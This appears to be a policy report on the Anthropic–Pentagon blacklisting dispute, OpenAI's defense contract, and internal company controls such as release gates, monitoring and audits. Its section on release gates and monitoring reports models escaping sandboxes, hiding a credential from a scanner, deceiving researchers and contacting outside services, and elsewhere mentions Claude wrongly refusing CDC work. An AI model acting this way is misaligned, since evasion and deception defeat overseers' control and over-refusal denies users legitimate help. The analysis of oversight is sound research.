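Anthropic reached its classified customers mainly through other companies. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and AWS to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on partners' platforms. That July Anthropic won its own two-year Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million.

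Anthropic loosened its usage policy for these customers. In June 2024 it announced that it would let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its other bans, including the one on malicious cyber operations. The district court found that by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations. Someone who relied on the 2024 announcement would have underestimated the exceptions Anthropic granted.

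The Pentagon's version of the policy kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision, throughout. The partners agreed to the policy, so the contracts with integrators included these rules. In this respect Anthropic did better than OpenAI, whose old military ban apparently never applied to Microsoft's customers.

#### What Anthropic could see

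The contract included the two bans but gave Anthropic no way to check whether the Pentagon was following them. The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. The court described the bans as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

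Anthropic could still ask its partners questions, but doing so was risky. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3, 2026, capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic later told the Pentagon that it had no objection to this use, and the Pentagon maintained that the contract clearly permitted it. The Pentagon still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

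No public evidence shows that anyone used Claude for either forbidden purpose. But Anthropic had so little access that it would probably not have known, so the lack of reported violations is weak evidence that the bans worked.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that the emails became public at the end of June 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two bans.

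Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he said that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

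On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but he gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

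That week the Pentagon also offered terms that included some of Anthropic's wording on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside whenever it considered this necessary, according to a source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

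Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the consequences of working with it. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. A refusal of this kind can win goodwill from employees and customers, but it would have been a reckless way to seek it, given what Hegseth had threatened.

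In this dispute, Anthropic kept its published limits when a large customer objected. This is the clearest known case of a safety rule binding an AI company's commercial side, but it may not be typical, because the chief executive negotiated personally and the rest of the industry was watching. A sales manager negotiating the same limits with a less prominent customer would have had less authority and less reason to hold firm.

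### The Pentagon's argument

*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael explained the Pentagon's position. He said that when he took over responsibility for AI, he found 25 pages of restrictions in the contract, including bans on using the model for battlefield management and missile defense. He argued that a company that sells the military a plane does not decide where the military may fly it.

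Michael also said he asked Anthropic about a scenario in which the military had two minutes to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile. By his account, Anthropic answered that he should call and they would work it out. He acknowledged that the company denies this exchange. He made a similar claim in a court declaration, saying that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to a ban.

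Even if Anthropic never gave that answer, the problem remains that officers cannot stop to interpret a supplier's policy during an attack. CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served in Kabul, compares it to planning with coalition troops whose governments restricted how they could be used. A district might have 2,500 soldiers, of whom only 100 could go on combat missions. An officer working with several AI models, each with its own rules, could face a similar problem.

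The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose an AI company's executives. Allowing Anthropic to forbid a lawful military operation for good reasons would also allow another company to forbid one for bad reasons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses once the military depends on its product. Michael said the Pentagon was relying on this one vendor at the time and needed a chance to bring in others.

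Neither the customer nor the developer can fully inspect what training has put into a model. The government feared that Anthropic might build its moral judgments into a future version without disclosing them. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude had already refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic had not intended this and helped fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

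These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to prefer a supplier without such limits, and Amodei accepted that it could choose one. They are much weaker reasons to blacklist Anthropic. Anthropic gave up everything in the 25 pages except the two bans. It also could not have switched Claude off during an attack, because it had no access to models once they were running on Pentagon systems, and the government stopped arguing otherwise in the California case. Hidden refusals are a risk with any developer's model, and a developer could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still train them in.

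### How the two court rulings differ

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a separate court. It won in San Francisco on August 27, 2026, and lost in Washington on September 25.

| Issue | August: District Court, San Francisco | September: D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Designation under a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the wider bans by Trump and Hegseth | Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
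| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, even with good motives |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once a model is deployed | Anthropic shapes each new version through training |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
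| Notice to Anthropic | Had to come before the measures | Could come afterwards, given the urgency |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the exclusion in place |

The statutes differ mostly on motive. The law in the August case targets adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. Judge Rita Lin read it as applying to covert attacks, not to a company that openly disagreed about a contract.

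The 2018 law, codified at 41 U.S.C. § 4713 according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), has a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. It answered the argument that deployed models never change by saying that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever and that Anthropic decides how to train the new ones. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

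In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words like "sabotage" and should likewise mean something deceptive. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording indicated a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better suited to a case about contract terms. The majority's concern about unexpected shutdowns relates to how a model behaves, and a company does not change that behavior by agreeing to a contract that permits every lawful use.

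The rulings on the two statutes can both stand, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The two courts' explanations of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit treated the government as a customer rejecting a supplier over an essential term. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the bans for two years, had granted Anthropic a high-level security clearance in that time, and had raised the supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. The measures she reviewed also extended to civilian agencies and to contractors' private business, which goes well beyond choosing a supplier.

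As a result, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors end all their other business with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a period that ended in early September.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed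 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The September ruling makes it riskier for other developers to insist on a limit. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat, though. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

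### OpenAI's February agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The company published several clauses as evidence that the contract protects these limits, but the clauses are narrower than the limits.

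#### What the original clauses restrict

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The last phrase might support OpenAI if it wanted to block a dangerous but lawful use. But the published text does not identify the protocols or who decides when they apply.

The weapons clause forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. Bloomberg noted that the commitment Altman had announced stayed close to this policy and was less strict than Anthropic's limit.

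The contract also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before use. The testing requirement is a useful safeguard, but the Pentagon had already imposed it on itself.

The ban on high-stakes automated decisions has the same structure as the weapons clause. It applies only to decisions that existing rules already require a human to approve. The clause would not forbid an automated decision merely because OpenAI considered the stakes too high, although a social credit system might well be illegal in the United States for other reasons.

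On surveillance, the original contract required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, several statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. It forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implies that it allowed some constrained monitoring. The clause on domestic law enforcement similarly forbade only what was not permitted by other laws and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing.

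Repeating the law in a contract has some use, because OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke one of these laws, without waiting for Congress or a court to act. But this kind of contract does not preserve a company's own limits on legal conduct, which were the subject of Anthropic's dispute.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits. The published clauses support this only in part. They cite the directive on autonomous weapons by date, but phrases such as "applicable law" and "Department policy" would ordinarily include later changes. The rest of the contract may settle whether those changes apply.

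#### The March 2 amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance to their agreement three days after reaching it. The amendment forbids intentionally using the system to surveil Americans inside the United States. The Pentagon also agreed that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans with personal data bought from companies.

The term on purchased data is the most valuable of those published. Agencies have treated buying such data as a lawful way to obtain it without a warrant, so the contract seems to forbid something the law may allow. The term is also firmer than its counterpart in Google's later agreement, which states only that the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance.

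The amendment still has weak points. A government lawyer could argue from its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", that it forbids nothing the law permits, though its explicit mention of purchased data suggests otherwise. It also covers only intentional surveillance. Amodei had warned Michael that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended, and the amendment would not clearly forbid that.

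According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This assurance excludes some of the agencies most likely to use the service for surveillance. But it does not appear in the published contract language, and it would not apply to an agency outside the Pentagon that bought OpenAI's models separately.

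#### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI argues that its technical arrangements protect the limits better than words alone could. Under the agreement, its models run only in the cloud, and the company does not supply them for edge devices (computers in or near the equipment they control). OpenAI concludes from this that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons.

Cloud-only deployment restricts where a model runs more reliably than what the military uses it for. It makes some weapons much harder to build, because a drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a distant data center. OpenAI can also withdraw a cloud service more easily than a copy stored on a drone. But a cloud model could still choose targets from surveillance images and send them to a weapon that stays connected. Bloomberg points out that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems too.

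The restriction is also specific to this agreement. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and defense software, to improve systems that protect troops against drone attacks. OpenAI's models are also part of an entry in the drone-swarm contest that Google left. A team led by Applied Intuition planned to use them to turn spoken orders into digital instructions, which OpenAI considers consistent with its usage policy. Having a person give the orders may satisfy a requirement for human control, but the work comes close to directing autonomous weapons, which OpenAI promised not to do. Both projects reach the military through an integrator, and the published February clauses do not show that the cloud-only condition covers them. They may therefore fall outside it, although OpenAI could have put similar conditions into its contracts with the integrators.

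#### The safety stack and cleared staff

OpenAI runs its own safety stack for the Pentagon and says it has "full discretion" over it. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. If they work on the classified network as described, OpenAI can detect and block uses that Anthropic could not see.

Classifiers can recognize dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, but a request often does not reveal its purpose. Matching names in two spreadsheets could help an analyst find a foreign spy or track American protesters. Splitting a surveillance project into small requests would make it even harder to detect.

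OpenAI also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". They can ask what a project is for and notice patterns that software misses. However, OpenAI has not published how many there are, how much of the government's use they can see, or whether any of them can stop a project. The government can revoke their clearances, and secrecy laws would prevent them from describing a classified violation in public. If their main job is to make the model useful to the customer, they may also be reluctant to question that customer.

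It is unclear what would happen if a classifier blocked a lawful request that the Pentagon considered urgent. The published clauses do not include the discretion OpenAI says it has. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes this a bigger problem for OpenAI, because a developer that can update classifiers on a running system has more power to stop it from working than Anthropic had. OpenAI's acceptance of all lawful purposes may make the Pentagon trust it more, but the court's majority defined the risk by what a supplier can do.

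#### OpenAI's claim about its competitors

OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had reduced their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record largely supports this claim about Anthropic. Claude Gov still had some trained safeguards, but its monitor could not block requests, and Anthropic could not enforce the two bans. Albergotti's report that Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models also fits OpenAI's description.

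OpenAI has better means of detecting violations, but its contract forbids less than Anthropic's did, so it does not necessarily protect more. Anthropic's bans covered lawful conduct, whereas most of OpenAI's published clauses do not. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor in a bitter dispute, and OpenAI's cloud restriction alone is a real constraint. Still, no outsider has tested whether the classifiers can enforce OpenAI's limits on classified work.

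OpenAI disclosed the agreement, which is best described as granting the Pentagon an exception to the limits that the company can set for other customers. If the Pentagon used the system for something legal that OpenAI had promised not to support, it would probably not breach the contract's weapons and automated-decision clauses, and OpenAI's promise would be ineffective. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

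### Three ways to hold a limit

These agreements use contractual prohibitions, references to existing law, and technical safeguards to limit what the military does with a model.

| Method | Main example | Can it forbid lawful uses? | How would the developer discover a violation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual prohibition | Anthropic's two bans | Yes | From the customer, an integrator or a leak | The customer can reject the term or hide a violation |
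| Reference to law | Most of OpenAI's February clauses | No | From the same sources, or from a court or Congress | The government interprets the law and may be able to change it |
| Technical safeguard | OpenAI's classifiers and cloud-only deployment | Yes, if the developer controls it | From its own monitoring | Software often cannot identify a user's purpose |

A contractual prohibition is the most direct way to apply a published safety rule to a sale. It can name the forbidden use in words that both sides understand, and an integrator can pass it on. But if the developer can't see how the customer then uses the model, it depends on the customer's honesty. Anthropic kept its rule in the contract and did not ignore it, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the rule worked. The only certain effect since the dispute is that Anthropic has declined to authorize these uses. Its refusal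 has not stopped the Pentagon from seeking the same capabilities from other companies.

Customers accept references to law most easily because they give up little by doing so. For the same reason, these references are the most likely of the three to produce means–ends decoupling. A company can include its approved safety language in every contract, and the Pentagon can comply fully, while the conduct that worried the company's safety staff remains permitted. The March amendment is better because it names a specific practice, the use of purchased data to track Americans.

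Technical safeguards do not depend on the customer reporting its own violations, but they can miss a forbidden project made up of ordinary requests, or refuse legitimate work, as Claude did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A government customer may also insist on the right to change the safeguards, which the Pentagon reportedly obtained from Google.

The most credible arrangement would combine an explicit prohibition with monitoring by people who understand the customer's work and can suspend the service. Anthropic had the prohibition without the monitoring. OpenAI has some monitoring, and since March it has also had a fairly explicit prohibition on deliberate domestic surveillance, so its agreement may well protect against such surveillance better than Anthropic's did. Anthropic's wording on autonomous weapons was stronger, but the company lost the contract by insisting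 on it.

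## Which arrangements inside a company make commitments bind the sales side?

Anthropic's chief executive personally defended the company's limits in its negotiations with the Pentagon. Few deals get that much attention from a chief executive, so a safety rule will bind the sales side only if the company applies it whenever it approves models, signs contracts, and pays and supervises its staff. AI companies have used some of these procedures to stop or delay a model, but there is much less evidence that any of these procedures has stopped a sale.

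### Release gates

A release gate keeps a model out of every channel until someone approves it. It mainly guards against a company ignoring its rules, for example by not running a test it promised.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. The safeguards differ by stage, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model and monitoring it. In staff use, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so safety depends more on the model's own behavior and on classifiers. After release, OpenAI also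 investigates customers who may be misusing the model.

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the safety staff who review a model. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards that leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning.

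OpenAI wants to develop such documents into safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework for them. A good safety case could help on the commercial side because whoever writes it has to state the assumptions. If the argument for releasing a model depends on monitoring, it fails for any customer who gets the model unmonitored. But a safety case becomes a formality if the team that wants to launch the model writes it and nobody with authority tries to prove it wrong.

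A gate also works only as well as its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company gave to a limited number of staff. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted them on a public code-sharing website. In another task, it split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI detected this kind of behavior through monitoring after its tests had missed it. The company then paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions. A customer who runs a model without monitoring lacks this second way to catch what the tests missed.

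### The models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The launch had been due in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

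OpenAI gave up a product that it expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But the loss was limited. OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that month, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI's commercial staff had their own reasons to accept the decision. Withholding a model that customers like but that endangers other people would be a harder test.

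GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that September, came closer to such a test. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI added them and released the model. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold. These delays cost OpenAI money, but it still put the model on sale.

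Anthropic's hold on general release is broader because it applies to every new frontier model until the company's filters against misuse improve. Amodei also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted the delay. He had already called for slower AI development in a September essay, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic can still sell the models it has already released, so the cost of the hold depends on how long it lasts and what competitors launch in the meantime.

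Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the steps a move in the right direction that did not go far enough. Forecasters at Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But a decision that does little to reduce risk can still cost a company a lot. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had "real commercial consequences". He has an interest in presenting the decision as a sacrifice, but ChatGPT's early success makes his claim plausible.

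All these decisions were about models, and none involved refusing a particular customer or removing a term from a contract. They are therefore good evidence that gates can work for launches, but almost no evidence that they work for sales. Senior leaders decide on a launch once, with the test results in front of them and the press waiting. Contracts come up all year, the people deciding on them have often never seen the test results, and few outsiders will learn what was agreed.

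Anthropic's hold does not cover sales to selected customers, such as governments, and these sales may be the riskiest. Writing for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

Some controls apply to individual customers. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with each customer's access approved separately, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI also limits its strongest cyber and biology capabilities to professionals it has vetted, through its Daybreak and Rosalind programs. Such vetting establishes who the customer is, but does not necessarily cover the terms on which they get the model.

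### Safety approval of contracts

A company can require its safety staff to approve any contract above a set level of risk. The criteria might include military or police customers, classified networks, resale rights and reduced monitoring. This helps catch sales channels that the published rules don't cover, because someone has to check whether the rules apply to the deal. It also prevents salespeople from granting exceptions on their own. For this to work, the safety staff need a veto that the head of sales cannot overrule.

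Google Cloud's record shows why reviewers need the power to refuse a deal. Its ethics committee had that power and stopped a credit-scoring project. The lawyers and consultants who warned about Project Nimbus could only advise, and Google signed the contract, although their warnings were at least as well founded as the objections to credit scoring.

Anthropic has documented a process closer to safety approval for contracts. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy assigned a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic at 75 percent on documenting an executive in charge of risk, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft at 25 percent each. But the Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, so a contract that allowed domestic surveillance could have been consistent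 with it.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. That strategy could include whether the model is sold directly or through a reseller. But the framework does not require approval for individual contracts or resellers.

Contract approval becomes a formality if reviewers first see a deal after the price and terms are settled, since refusing it would then embarrass the company in front of a customer. The same happens if the threshold for review is so high that almost no deals reach them. An outsider might judge the process by how many deals the reviewers changed or refused, but a low number could mean either that they approve everything or that the sales staff have learned which deals are not worth proposing.

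### Safeguards that the developer runs

A developer that runs its own classifiers and monitoring, as OpenAI does in its arrangement with the Pentagon, does not have to trust a salesperson or a reseller to pass on a rule. The developer can catch violations in any channel whose traffic passes through its systems.

Monitoring has led OpenAI to make at least one expensive decision, to suspend training and testing of its most capable models until October 1, 2026. On September 20, an AI agent in training at the company had found a gap in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central system, the Control Room, that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports.

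This happened on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could see everything and shut it down. The Control Room manages research jobs, and OpenAI may not have the same visibility or control over a model running in a cloud provider's data center. OpenAI reports that it now monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company. The exceptions may be few, but they could include use by the customers who insisted most on privacy.

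Monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing OpenAI needs during development, according to eWeek. A company under pressure to cut costs might keep the system running but have fewer people read its alerts. This would weaken the safeguard without anyone deciding to abandon it, and every policy document would still list it.

### A register of exceptions

An exception register is a single list of every customer for whom the company has waived a safety rule. A useful entry would name the rule, the reason, the person who approved the waiver and the date it expires. The register does not stop anyone from granting a waiver, but it lets managers see when individual waivers have become general practice. It also helps outsiders and auditors tell whether a rule was waived or ignored.

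As cloud providers, Microsoft and Google must already keep some record of the customers they have approved for reduced monitoring. They could publish totals without naming anyone, such as the number of exempt customers, their share of use and how many are government agencies. The case for publishing rests more on reasoning than on known examples of a register changing a decision.

A register of exceptions will never include an exemption that the company doesn't regard as an exception. Google, for example, exempts customers with a Master Agreement by default, and nobody has to approve it. A register could therefore look short and well kept even if the largest exemption was in the standard terms. OpenAI's policy on disclosing safety incidents would probably miss such exemptions too, because an authorized exemption is not an incident.

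The company also chooses what the public version contains. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) concludes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that a long report may still be incomplete.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors report to the board, not to the departments they inspect. To check whether a usage policy is followed, they could take a random sample of signed contracts and count how many include it, then look at those customers' settings to see whether monitoring is on. This is the most direct way to find out whether rules are being ignored, and it would fill the biggest gap in the evidence about AI companies, since hardly anyone outside them has seen the contracts.

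Stelling and colleagues found that governance is the area where developers could improve most by copying each other. A framework that combined the best existing provisions would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Audits and risk officers do not depend on unsolved research problems, and other high-risk industries use them to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

OpenAI describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk management follows the Frontier Governance Framework, and promises to assess the framework at least once a year. If the assessment finds a breach of the European rules, the company will draw up a plan to correct it. But OpenAI's legal department also manages changes to the framework, so it is partly checking its own work. The framework also doesn't describe checking a sample of sales contracts.

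OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but the agreements cover the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had pledged to give assessors the same access as employees, which might have let them read contracts too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the scheme falls short of that pledge.

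An audit is ceremonial if it checks that every file contains a completed risk form but not whether anyone used the form to make a decision. A better test would be to open an account through a reseller, send requests that the usage policy forbids, and see whether anyone notices. Unlike checking the paperwork, this could reveal that a rule is ineffective even when everyone follows it.

### Boards, trusts and public-benefit duties

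A board committee can overrule executives who put a sale ahead of a safety rule. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, and it must consider only the company's mission when it decides on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. It is better evidence than most boards can offer, because Kolter gave it under oath and the committee changed a product's schedule. However, both requests concerned models rather than particular sales.

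The committee also receives material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI promises to publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. This makes it harder for the company to quietly revise a rule after making a sale that violates it. The promise doesn't cover the usage policy, which is the document most likely to block a contract.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. These arrangements protect directors who want to turn down revenue but do much less to force reluctant directors to do so. They have no effect on a contract that the board never hears about.

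A committee becomes a formality when executives control what it sees. It may meet before each launch, see a presentation and approve the model without ever learning that the government sales team has agreed to switch off one of the safeguards it was shown. A standing request to see every exemption above a certain size would take the directors little time.

### Sales targets and pay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei has warned that commercial incentives can drive AI companies into a race to the bottom. A company can change those incentives for its salespeople by withholding commission until a contract passes safety review, or by reclaiming it if the deal turns out to have broken the rules. It can also give salespeople full credit for deals that the safety staff refuse, so that they don't lose out by reporting a risky customer. These measures mainly address cases where staff ignore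 the rules, especially when they do so because following them brings no reward.

In 2024, after serious security failures, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security goals. This is a partial precedent, because cybersecurity is easier to measure than the proper use of a model, and senior leaders do not negotiate most contracts.

Westphal and Zajac found companies that announced pay plans and never used them. An AI company could likewise announce that safety counts toward bonuses and then never reduce one. Publishing how much pay it withheld, and for what kind of breach, would be more convincing. But heavy penalties give salespeople a reason to keep quiet when they discover a mistake in an old contract.

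### Reports from staff

Employees can notice things that reviewers and auditors do not know to look for. A support engineer may see how a customer really uses a model, and a lawyer may see that a clause was deleted. Protected reporting gives them someone to tell outside their own department and a promise that the company will not punish them.

At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publish a safety incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, which creates a conflict of interest when the group reviewed the decision that led to the incident. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. The route to the board matters because an officer who approved a doubtful contract should not also judge complaints about it.

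The known cases suggest that informal reports have done more than the official channels. OpenAI's board learned of Microsoft's test in India from an employee's passing question. The former Google employee who complained about CloudEx went to the SEC, and it is not known whether they complained to anyone at Google first. Successful internal reports rarely become public, though, so the official channels may work better than they appear to.

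A reporting system fails quietly when staff don't hear what happened to earlier reports, because they then assume that nothing happened. It also fails if salespeople do not know the safety rules well enough to recognize a breach.

### A request to switch off monitoring

A hypothetical defense ministry asks a cloud reseller for an advanced model with monitoring switched off, because it does not want outsiders reading its prompts. The developer's usage policy forbids mass surveillance, and its safety reviewers approved the model on the assumption that someone would monitor how it was used. The reseller runs its own copy of the model and is eager for the contract.

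| Arrangement | What would catch the request | How it would get through |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | The approval covers monitored use only, and someone compares the request with it | The model already has general approval |
| Contract approval | The reseller needs the developer's consent to reduce monitoring | The reseller can decide alone |
| Developer-run safeguards | The ministry's traffic passes through the developer's systems | The traffic stays on the reseller's computers |
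| Exception register | Every exemption needs a named approver and a reason | The reseller offers unmonitored use as a standard option |
| Internal audit | Auditors can inspect the reseller's settings | Auditors see only the developer's own contracts |
| Board committee | Military exemptions go to the committee | The committee reviews only model launches |
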